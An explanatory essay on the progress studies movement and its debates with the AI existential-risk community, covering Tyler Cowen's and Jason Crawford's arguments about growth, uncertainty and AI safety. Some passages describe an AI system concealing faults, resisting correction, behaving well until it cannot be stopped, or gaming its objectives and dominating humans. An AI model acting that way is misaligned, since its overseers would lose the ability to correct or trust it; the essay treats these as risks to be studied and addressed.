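# Progress studies and its disputes with the AI existential-risk community

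## What progress studies is and how it met the existential-risk community

Progress studies is an intellectual movement that asks why living standards rise and how to make them rise faster. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, named it in a 2019 essay for The Atlantic. Its members write about science funding, housing, energy, medicine and economic history. Many of them read and argue with the existential-risk community, which fears that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation. The two groups agree on much but disagree about how fast companies should build AI.

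### The 2019 proposal

*We Need a New Science of Progress* (Collison and Cowen, 2019) defines progress as "the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has raised standards of living over the past couple of centuries. The definition covers both a new vaccine and a better way to run a factory. It also includes a value judgement, since only change for the better counts as progress.

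They complained that the people who study these things work separately. Suppose a ministry wants to know how to find and train the most talented students. Psychometricians know which tests predict success, sociologists study how networks help identify talent, and economists have traced the communities that inventors come from. These researchers may not attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals, so the ministry has no single field to consult.

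Collison and Cowen distinguished the new field by its purpose, placing it "closer to medicine than biology". An anthropologist studies scientists at work to understand them, whereas a student of progress would ask how scientists, and the people who fund and judge them, ought to act. Collison and Cowen proposed to measure the field's success by whether it found interventions that speed up progress, and by how widely universities, funding agencies and companies adopted them.

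### Has progress slowed?

Cowen wanted progress studies to help remedy a slowdown. He had argued in a 2011 book, *The Great Stagnation*, that America had used up the easy gains of modern history. Within a week of the Atlantic essay, he and Ben Southwood, a British policy researcher, published a review of the evidence, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019). As a narrowly economic measure, they preferred total factor productivity, the part of output growth left over after accounting for extra labour, capital and land. If output grows by ten units and additional inputs explain nine of them, productivity accounts for the remaining one. This residual reflects better management as well as better science, and it lags behind discovery by years or decades.

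In the United States, this measure grew by well over 2 percent a year between 1919 and 1948, and by about 2 percent a year from then until 1973. Growth averaged about 0.5 percent from 1973 to 1995, revived in the late 1990s, and fell well below 1 percent after the 2008 financial crisis. The output from a given set of inputs doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent annual growth, but takes nearly 140 years to double at 0.5 percent.

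The review's other main evidence came from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared the rate of improvement in a field with the number of people working on it. Chip makers kept doubling the density of their chips, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists estimated that research productivity across the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

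Cowen and Southwood called this perhaps the strongest piece of evidence for a slowdown, but still thought it too gloomy. Many people counted as researchers spend their time on teaching and paperwork. Scientists' wages have not dropped the way such a collapse would suggest. The most productive new fields may have no 1960s baseline, so a comparison over time leaves them out. Cowen and Southwood also found that the slowdown appears mostly in per-person measures. World output, the number of scientists and the volume of published research were all growing fast, so a reader who cares about totals may see no crisis in the same data.

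Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* (2025) later disputed the cause. Bloom and his co-authors infer the supply of ideas from growth, so in their method anything that keeps a good idea from reaching customers looks like a shortage of ideas. The article cites a study by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents directly. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50 percent higher than in 1977, though the data were too noisy to be sure of a rise. Breakthrough patents, meaning those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, had tripled per research dollar. Meanwhile, less productive American firms had gained market share from more productive ones. On this account, the problem is in markets and reforming laboratories will not fix it.

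Patents are a shaky measure, though. Cowen and Southwood had pointed out that firms now have more ability and more incentive to file them, and they read a similar text-based index as showing that breakthroughs fell steeply in the 1990s. The evidence that productivity growth has fallen looks solid, but the explanation doesn't, and a movement that wants to reverse the fall needs to know what caused it.

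Cowen himself has since tentatively suggested that the stagnation may be ending. Scott Alexander (2024) reports in *Notes From The Progress Studies Conference* that advances in AI, solar power, space and biotechnology persuaded Cowen. In the movement's own account, AI is therefore one of the technologies helping to end the stagnation.

### The academics' objection

Many scholars thought the proposal presumptuous. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist writing for Project Syndicate in 2019, reported "a flurry of righteous indignation". She noted that many economists already study why technology clusters form where they do and why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did. *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, published in the history of science magazine Lady Science, was much ruder. It accused the pair of taking credit for inventing interdisciplinary research and of forgetting that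 American corporations and the American state had pursued progress throughout the Cold War. *Can progress studies contribute to knowledge?*, written by historians for The Conversation, identified a precedent in 1668, when Joseph Glanvill of the Royal Society published a survey of how knowledge had advanced to encourage further advances.

Cowen answered the charge of ignoring predecessors by saying that *We Need a New Science of Progress* discusses them in at least nine paragraphs. Adam Thierer, a writer on technology policy, gave a better reply in *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). He granted that the older disciplines together might already amount to the new field, but said that economists and historians mostly talk to others in their own disciplines. Coyle partly agreed. She thought Collison and Cowen were "on to something" because universities reward narrow publication and neglect large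 questions. One question she raised was why early industrial automation hurt the typical worker while mid-twentieth-century mass production came with high employment and broadly shared prosperity. The defence that holds up is that progress studies brings a new practical aim to an old topic.

That defence doesn't answer the critics' other complaint, which was about the word "progress" itself. Lady Science asked who profits and who suffers, and objected to histories that excuse experiments on enslaved women as a regrettable step towards a greater good. The historians in The Conversation pointed to the drainage of the English fens in the seventeenth century, which destroyed local environments and ways of life. A practical aim makes such questions more pressing, because anyone who wants to improve a society needs a view of what would make it better. Doctors can mostly take their goal for granted.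 A reader commenting on Thierer's *Where is “Progress Studies” Going?* observed that nobody campaigns against health, whereas plenty of people doubt that progress is desirable. Students of progress therefore also have to argue that their goal is worth pursuing.

### From essay to movement

Progress studies developed mostly outside universities, so the argument over whether it was a proper discipline mattered little. Alexander compares it to gender studies, because studying the subject holds together a network of scientists, activists, entrepreneurs and journalists who want large changes. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer and startup founder, leads its main organisation, the Roots of Progress Institute, with Collison and Cowen as advisers. The institute trains writers through a fellowship, supports an online discussion site called the Progress Forum, and holds an annual conference,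 which drew more than 350 people in 2025. The magazine Works in Progress started in 2020 and now belongs to Stripe. Southwood is its executive editor.

People in progress studies hold a range of political views. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford, 2024), a published exchange of letters, Crawford lists libertarian advocates of growth, left-leaning "supply-side progressives", campaigners for more housing, and reformers of research institutions. He writes that they share the conviction that science, technology and economic growth are good and that there should be more of them.

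### The AI existential-risk community

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The second category includes disasters that people survive. Max Daniel (2021) points out in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* that permanent stagnation would qualify, so the existential-risk community also counts the outcome that people in progress studies fear most as a risk, though not as one of its top concerns.

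The AI existential-risk community is made up of researchers, writers and funders who treat advanced AI as an existential risk. Many come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Others come from the rationalist forums, online communities devoted to clear reasoning. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk and Crawford's correspondent in the exchange, traces these movements to roughly 2007 to 2009. Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were then at Oxford developing Giving What We Can, which focused on global poverty, and Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working out which charities their evaluator, GiveWell, should recommend. Meanwhile, Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. These groups have worked together ever since without fully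 merging.

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now, gives some people who worry about existential risk a reason to put extinction first, since it would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Collier shares the fear of extinction but is not a longtermist. She is concerned about technologies that may arrive in the next few decades.

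The central worry about AI is that developers could lose the ability to correct a system whose goals differ from what they intended. They train advanced systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing the goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing something else. In a weak system, developers notice the fault and correct it. A system more capable than people at planning and persuasion might conceal the fault or block the correction, even without malice, because correction would interfere with its goal. Engineers made boilers and aircraft safe by surviving accidents and fixing their causes, but the first serious AI failure could leave nobody able to fix anything.

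### Common ground and the first parting

Daniel, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the two groups were probably closer to each other than either was to any other popular worldview. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain in human well-being that most people undervalue. Both grew, in Collier's phrase, out of "California techies crossed with wonky economists", and they share readers, money and venues. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder, has made grants in innovation policy and in the study of how science works. Saloni Dattani, a founding editor of Works in Progress, advises the organization, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The 2025 progress conference took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that effective altruists and rationalists run, according to an attendee's account, *Inside the Minds Building the Future* (2025).

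Even when effective altruists and progress people want the same invention, they tend to want it for different reasons. Effective altruists are interested in far-ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs as a defence against an engineered pandemic. Collier remembers guessing that progress people would like the lamps because ordinary colds and flu reduce productivity, and Crawford tweeted the same point about two days later.

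The two communities disagree about the future. Daniel writes that effective altruists, if asked for the most consequential developments in history, would list the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb alongside the Industrial Revolution, and that they fear the next invention like the bomb. Crawford (2021), in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, pictures humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both communities think the trip is good and that going faster would be better, as long as the car doesn't crash, though many other passengers are yelling to slow down and some want to turn around. People on the existential-risk side believe the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates, while people in progress studies believe it is already losing speed and want to re-accelerate first and work on steering second.

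Much of this disagreement depends on whether progress would continue if left alone. According to Crawford, effective altruists see progress as nearly unstoppable, so their best efforts might delay it by only a decade or two, giving them that long to prevent extinction. He and his allies see it as fragile, because most inventive periods in history were short and then died out. If they are right, deliberate delay could do lasting damage. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford also argued that if faster progress would end poverty a century sooner, forgoing it would come close to being a global catastrophe in its own right. He asked whether the other side would accept a loss of any size for a slight reduction in existential risk.

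Effective altruists usually favour differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The question leaves this position out because it offers only a choice between more speed and less.

The two groups also disagree about whether anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Effective altruists are comfortable putting a number on it, which they call p(doom). Progress people more often invoke Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which there are too many unknowns to support a probability. Cowen would build his 2023 essay on AI around a refusal to estimate such probabilities. Collier also dislikes p(doom), because it lumps very different outcomes together and makes guesses look more rigorous than they are. But she thinks total agnosticism is too strong a claim, because it implies that nobody can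 say whether the coming decades will bring runaway machine intelligence or business as usual.

### Progress studies and accelerationism

Outsiders often confuse progress studies with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a louder online movement that took shape in 2022 and whose name plays on effective altruism. Its followers want companies to build AI as fast as possible and reject most restraint. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which shares the progress movement's enthusiasm for growth, markets and invention but goes much further. He listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among his enemy ideas, and he called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder.

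Progress studies has no shared creed about AI. Crawford wants developers to test models thoroughly before release, and the subtitle of his exchange with Collier is a joke about hoping Andreessen doesn't read it "and polarize everyone again". Most of the people Alexander talked to at the movement's first conference, in 2024, were worried about AI safety, although he thought one might expect such a gathering to be full of natural accelerationists. Most still supported AI, awkwardly, out of a general loyalty to progress. He joked that they believed AI could threaten the human race within ten years, and that with enough hard work they could get it down to five. He allowed that his sample may have been skewed.

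## Tyler Cowen's case for going ahead without a forecast

### Growth as a moral aim

Cowen set out the ethics behind his view of AI in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), a book from Stripe's publishing arm. He argues that a society should seek the highest rate of growth it can sustain without violating human rights, which he treats as nearly absolute. No gain in output would justify killing innocent people, for example. His measure of growth, which he calls Wealth Plus, adds things like leisure, unpaid work at home and a healthy environment to ordinary GDP.

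Cowen gives growth this priority because it compounds. Over a century, an economy that grows by 1 percent a year reaches about 2.7 times its starting income, and one that grows by 2 percent reaches about 7.2 times. If a government raised everyone's income by 10 percent at once but permanently slowed growth from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, the country would be richer for about 97 years and poorer in every year after that. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the later years count. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. Cowen refuses to discount future well-being merely because it lies in the future, so for him the later losses outweigh the earlier gains.

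Someone who cares that much about the distant future also has reason to care whether anyone will be alive then. Cowen accepts this, and the book treats the stability of civilisation as a goal alongside its growth rate. Longtermists start from nearly the same premise and conclude that preventing extinction comes first, so it wasn't obvious that Cowen would disagree with them about AI.

### The 2023 essay

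In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen (2023) published "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history" on Marginal Revolution, the blog he runs with the economist Alex Tabarrok. The Free Press, an online magazine, republished it that May as "There Is No Turning Back on AI".

Cowen begins by saying that nearly all living Americans have lived in unusual conditions. Their country dominated much of the world and kept them fairly safe, and no truly radical technology overturned their lives. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". He thinks AI will end the technological calm, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance. He expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, though he grants that there will be a lot of bad.

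Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he links it to the wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea of what was coming, yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He makes the same point about fire and fossil fuels. He argues that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the medium-term or long-term ones.

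From this he draws a position he calls radical agnosticism, in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considers extinction caused by AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future. He argues that intelligent people talk themselves into expecting doom because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so the longer they reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become. He therefore declines to rebut the doom arguments on their own terms. He still supports work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

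Cowen then considers the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that staying put isn't an option, because the sheltered era is ending anyway. Americans face radical uncertainty with or without AI, he argues, and AI at least brings benefits, including help against other existential risks and a longer period of American dominance. If America waited, the world might get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He rules out international cooperation because governments can't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. He adds that a civilisation that turned away from more intelligence might lack the confidence to survive. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" and that "we already have."

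### Unpredictable or unstoppable?

Cowen claims both that nobody can predict what AI will do and that nobody can stop it. These claims need separate defences, because a government can halt a project whose results it can't foresee. The Free Press introduced the essay as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", but most of the essay is about prediction. And if nobody can stop AI, there is little point in advising people to go ahead.

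The claims are also hard to reconcile. The claim that nobody can stop AI is a forecast of how China, Congress and the companies will behave for years to come, and the claim that the good will outweigh the bad is a forecast of the results. Cowen could reasonably reply that he relies on broad historical patterns rather than detailed scenarios, but his critics can appeal to broad patterns too.

Even if AI is coming regardless, people still have to choose how to prepare for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* compared the debate to the one over Covid, in which one loud camp wanted permanent lockdown and another wanted to let the virus spread unchecked. In his account, a few well-placed people found a better course, which was to produce vaccines as fast as possible and rely on masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime. For AI, he wanted a crash programme of alignment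 research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine effort. Cowen's support for alignment work puts him closer to this position than his talk of plunging suggests, though funding some of it through a grant programme falls far short of a national emergency effort.

### What follows from not knowing

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, which Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and argues that not knowing what would happen next would reassure nobody.

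Alexander tries to reconstruct Cowen's argument in several ways. He suggests that Cowen may mean humanity has survived every major invention so far, so the base rate of extinction is about zero. Alexander responds that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one in the human line about a dozen times, and each time the earlier species was gone afterwards, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen doesn't give.

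Cowen may instead mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. Alexander objects that anyone can lengthen the list, and that adding aliens whose religion requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies doesn't make the starship any safer. He also rejects treating an unproven danger as zero. He recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

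Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also replied to the essay and objected to treating extinction as one specific scenario. In his view, once people have to compete with more capable AI systems for control and resources, many different paths lead to extinction, and survival depends on particular things going right.

Alexander put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He also said that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, which conflicts with his own objection about lists. Extinction gets 50 percent if the only alternative is survival, but much less if survival is divided into ten kinds. Total ignorance gives no reason to prefer either division, so it supports neither 50 percent nor "distant possibility". An estimate has to come from evidence about AI systems. Cowen's analogy with printing is weak on this point,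 because some technical predictions are much easier than social ones. An engineer who can't predict how nuclear power will change world politics may still be able to say that a particular reactor design could melt down.

Cowen's suspicion of long arguments holds up better. If an argument has eight steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole argument has only a 43 percent chance. People who have spent years on those steps can easily forget this. But as Mowshowitz points out, a disaster becomes more likely when more paths lead to it. Cowen doesn't discuss the number of paths, which matters as much as their length.

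### The demand for a formal model

Cowen also asked for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world when he appeared on EconTalk, an economics podcast. Researchers on pandemics and climate change publish models that others can criticise and test against data, and he had found nothing comparable for AI. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) shares a summary of the episode that describes him as arguing that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

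A model would help, because it forces its builder to state every assumption. Economists have since begun to write such models. *The Economics of p(doom)* by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, which the newsletter Faster, Please! discusses, examines scenarios of growth and extinction after the arrival of superintelligent AI. But an economic model mostly shows what follows from a given chance of catastrophe. Measuring that chance is harder, because nobody has a record of superintelligent systems comparable to the long temperature records that climate scientists use to check their models.

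The demand for a model also conflicts with radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, nobody can build a reliable model of them, so people worried about AI can't meet the demand even if they are right. It makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof: people who want the state to restrict a technology must first explain their reasoning.

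### The market test

Cowen also demands that worriers put money behind their beliefs. They could sell shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Or they could buy put options, which give the owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put allows its owner to sell at 70 within the year. The put is cheap because it is "out of the money", meaning that using it today would bring a loss. The owner can make 30 if the index falls to 40, and loses only the price of the put if the index never falls below 70.

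In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's portfolio invested for a rise. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, whose median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it will kill everyone. Chivers thought a short position would be a terrible idea in a boom and pointless after extinction. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble before anyone dies, when owners could sell their puts at a profit. He suspects that people worried about AI don't buy puts because, deep down, they don't expect it to turn out so badly.

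Another critic told Cowen that AI systems will already control all infrastructure by the time any humans start worrying about a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen replied that the critic is himself a human who is worried. If the evidence persuaded him, more evidence should persuade other investors, and prices should fall. If it will persuade nobody else, Cowen asked, why does the critic hold the view so strongly? This is a good reply to anyone who expects a series of worsening accidents, but it is weaker against the argument that a capable system would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, because public evidence might then never build up.

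Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was among those who objected, arguing in part that people worried about AI risk don't know which shares to short. Cowen replied that in that case they can't think the risk is very systemic, and that uncertainty about timing is no reason to hold no put options at all.

Even so, puts pay off only if share prices crash while the puts' owners are alive and markets still work. They pay nothing if extinction comes without warning, or if AI companies' profits keep rising while people gradually lose control. A chance of sudden extinction makes every investment less attractive than spending the money now, but it doesn't make shares worse than bonds or cash. It should therefore affect interest rates.

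Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. They used a standard economic result, in simple form r = ρ + γg. The interest rate after inflation is r, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the yearly chance that they won't live to see it. The expected growth of consumption is g, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and g is 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. If people expect 10 percent growth instead, they see less need to save for a rich future, and the rate rises to 11 percent. It also rises to 11 percent if they expect 2 percent growth and an 8 percent yearly chance of extinction, which likewise gives them less reason to save.

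High rates are therefore consistent with either rapid growth or catastrophe, but low rates are evidence against both. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind in the coming decades. This is evidence only of what traders believed. If they hadn't thought seriously about AI, the low rates are weak evidence about AI itself, and someone who disagreed with them could have profited by betting that rates would rise.

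Worriers can also act on the belief without trading anything. They could consume more now, as a post reprinted by Climateer Investing (2025) notes. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, offers them the money to do it. In Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he reports paying Greg Colburn $250, on the condition that Colburn repays $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn can expect to gain only if he thinks the chance of the world ending by then is more than half. Someone with Alexander's 33 percent should turn the bet down, so a refusal reveals very little about moderate worriers.

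Many people who worry about AI safety do invest according to their beliefs, but they bet on a boom. Matthew Yglesias writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the financial advice he gets from them is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay off if the market rises sharply. They think AI will become transformative and that this brings a nontrivial chance of extinction. The transformation matters more to an investor than the extinction risk, so the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that their portfolios look so much like the optimists'.

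Cowen had already dismissed such positions as "easy bets", because a person who is wrong about AI still earns a normal return on shares. That is true of a broad index fund, but not of a concentrated bet on AI or of the calls, which expire worthless if no boom comes. Aschenbrenner later founded Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, and Cowen reported in The Free Press that it lost $35 billion within two weeks in July 2026. These investors are risking money on the belief that AI will be powerful. Their trades provide almost no evidence about whether it will be dangerous, the part of their view that Cowen disputes.

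### Cowen's position in 2026

Cowen is agnostic about AI's future, but he has "never been convinced" that it will rise up and destroy the world, as quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He has also become more willing to forecast. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) notes that the least productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of an economy. As factories become more efficient, wages rise everywhere, so services whose productivity barely improves become more expensive. Many of these sectors are governmental or depend on subsidies, and he expects them to adopt AI slowly. According to the keynote summary in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he thinks such human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

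These are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which the 2023 essay said nobody was good at making. They are also more relevant to jobs and institutions than to extinction. Slow adoption would limit how much of the economy a misbehaving system could reach, but it wouldn't make a very capable system easier to control.

Cowen's growth figure allows a rough check using the logic of *Stubborn Attachments*. Over a century, 2.5 percent growth multiplies income by about 11.8, compared with 7.2 at 2 percent. Delaying the faster growth by ten years would leave income about 5 percent lower from then on. Counting income alone, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about five percentage points, and a mistake if the whole risk were only 1 percent. Cowen could add other harms from delay, such as losing the lead to China. But the comparison requires some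 estimate of the risk, which he declines to give.

By July 2026, Cowen was drawing a less comforting conclusion from agnosticism. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried," because things feel pretty good now and can always get worse. He was talking about upheaval in careers and politics rather than extinction, but the reasoning is close to what Alexander had urged on him in 2023.

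He has also grown warier of American power. In 2023 he counted longer American dominance among the benefits of AI. In March 2026 he was still arguing against a slowdown, and the subtitle of his Free Press column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* warns that America's enemies won't slow down even if its own government does. Yet in a column passage reprinted in his Marginal Revolution post *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he included the United States. He recommended a mixture of accelerationism, capitalism and careful military procurement, with some of the anti-war movement's distrust of Washington.

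Cowen has barely changed his view on whether anyone can slow AI down. He told the DeepMind audience that he expects political movements against AI and some protectionism, which will slow it for a while. But people can do AI work from other countries, and he doesn't see how a country could keep a more productive technology out of its market for long. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much", and he thought that even bankruptcies among the big AI companies would leave the foundations in place. That same July, Fortune (2026) reported, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking for government help in building the tools to slow AI if that becomes necessary. Their agreement shows that people at fiercely competing companies can want a way to slow AI, though it doesn't answer Cowen's point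 about other countries.

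## Jason Crawford's case that safety is part of progress

Crawford shares Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and much of his distrust of long-range forecasts. But he sees safety as one of the products of progress, so he wants people who favour AI to look for its dangers and fix them.

### Safety as an achievement

Fire, flood, famine and disease have always killed people suddenly and at every age. Technology has reduced these dangers, but it has also brought boiler explosions, car crashes, toxic chemicals and radiation. Crawford accepts that genetic engineering or AI may one day threaten the whole species, and he considers such risks the best argument against charging ahead.

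Crawford sees safety as one of the dimensions along which technologies improve, alongside speed, cost and power. For example, steam engines got pressure valves, and surgeons adopted antiseptics. He also counts better drug trials as pharmaceutical progress, even though trials delay new medicines.

Crawford admits that safety often requires trade-offs, though an invention sometimes removes them. Light bulbs, for example, were brighter than gas lamps and started fewer fires. He thinks societies sometimes sacrifice too much for safety, as with airport screening, and sometimes too little, as may be the case with laboratory precautions against pathogens escaping. The public also blames regulators for deaths from a drug they approved, but rarely for deaths that a drug they blocked would have prevented.

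Counting safety as part of progress doesn't settle how much speed to give up for it. Someone could accept Crawford's definition and still defend a long pause on AI because they think a slower, safer path is the better kind of progress. Crawford has two separate arguments against this. The first is that most safety knowledge is specific to a technology and comes from the engineers who build it, so a general slowdown wouldn't produce it. The second is that broad progress protects people from dangers nobody has foreseen, as drugs effective against many viruses would in a new pandemic. He accepts bans on research only if they are narrow or temporary.

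### How factories became safer

One of Crawford's examples is the American factory of the early twentieth century. Crystal Eastman and William Hard publicised the deaths and injuries of industrial workers. Eastman investigated 526 workplace deaths in one year in the county around Pittsburgh. At the time, an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. Employers could often escape liability by blaming the worker or a colleague, so accidents cost them little.

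Around 1910, states began passing workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Crawford credits these laws with aligning the interests of owners and workers. If a machine had a one-in-twenty chance each year of causing an injury that cost its owner $1,000, a guard that prevented the injury would now save the owner an average of $50 a year. Many workers disliked goggles, hard hats and machine guards, which were uncomfortable or slowed them down, so managers also had to train them to use the equipment.

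All of this came after people had died. Much of the equipment was simple, and the new law gave owners a reason to buy it. Crawford concludes that safety depends on law, training and incentives as much as on inventions.

### Solutionism

Crawford applied this history to AI in *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (2023), an essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress. He thought the debate was splitting into complacent optimists, who dismissed the risks, and defeatist pessimists, who ignored the benefits and wanted to slow or stop development. His alternative, solutionism, means admitting that a problem is real and believing that effort can solve it.

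Crawford was writing mainly for the optimists, and asked them to imagine what they would think about AI safety if it weren't a political controversy. If software controls aircraft, power plants and financial markets, ordinary bugs can cause disasters, so they wouldn't have to believe that AI will develop its own goals to see a risk.

Cowen declines to answer the doom scenarios one by one, but Crawford wants technologists to "eagerly identify" risks and think them through. Engineers work this way because they have to know how something might fail before they can prevent the failure.

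Crawford also argued that the public was already worried, and that governments would adopt a remedy that stopped development unless someone offered one that let it continue. He feared a repeat of nuclear power, where in his view regulators approved almost nothing for decades. He preferred the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies have introduced cautiously and in stages. He understood why his allies distrusted talk of safety, which people have long used to oppose new inventions. In 1820s Britain, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one writer hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

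In his 2024 letters to Collier, Crawford said AI developers should test models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards, and plan ahead with something like responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He also said society should strengthen its defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. His model for testing was Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers devised standards for electrical components and building materials in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He credited their work with dramatically reducing fires. He compared Underwriters Laboratories to METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

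Crawford's interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast covered insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report flaws). Insurance could work on AI companies much as compensation laws worked on factories. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more, so they could save money by becoming safer. But this method weakens as the possible harm grows. A company and its insurers can't pay out more than they own, so the company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, and after an extinction no one could file a claim.

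Crawford opposes licences for AI chips or training runs, and any new agency with the power to approve AI systems before release, especially one that demands proof of safety. This fits awkwardly with his praise for drug trials, his best-known example of testing before release, because companies run those trials largely to satisfy an agency with that power. He could answer that the agency goes too far, as he believes it does, and that Underwriters Laboratories set its standards without being a government regulator, but the drug trials he praises would still depend on one.

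### Four lenses on AI risk

*Four lenses on AI risks* (2023) compares AI with more familiar things. If AI is software, it will have bugs, and some will appear only after release. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them in detail, so they don't understand the systems well. If AI is a complex system like the financial system, it could seem stable and then collapse with little warning.

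AI can also resemble an employee whose interests differ from the employer's. Someone chasing a bonus may hit the target in a way that hurts the company, and some people taught to follow rules merely learn to avoid getting caught. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where the principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. Crawford argues that, at a minimum, nobody should give an AI system more power than they would give a human, or watch it less closely.

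Finally, AI could resemble a more advanced culture or a more intelligent species. Western empires quickly dominated other societies, and humans came to dominate other animals. At best, people would live as well-kept pets, and at worst the AI would wipe them out, either deliberately or through neglect.

Programmers, bankers and employers handle their versions of the problem with methods such as tests, reserves and audits. The comparison with a more intelligent species offers no such method. Crawford calls it an extreme principal–agent problem, in which the agent is far more powerful than the principal. An audit works because somebody can act on its findings, and in this case perhaps nobody could.

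Crawford doesn't say how likely he thinks that is. He writes that people's worry about existential risk probably depends on whether they find such scenarios far-fetched or obvious, and the essay doesn't argue against a sudden takeoff, in which AI far surpasses human ability in a short time. In *As we may vibe* (March 2026), he describes gradual progress in which developers started with models that could only answer immediately, then added step-by-step reasoning, and later better tools and the ability to pursue goals. But gradual improvement could still produce a system that nobody can control.

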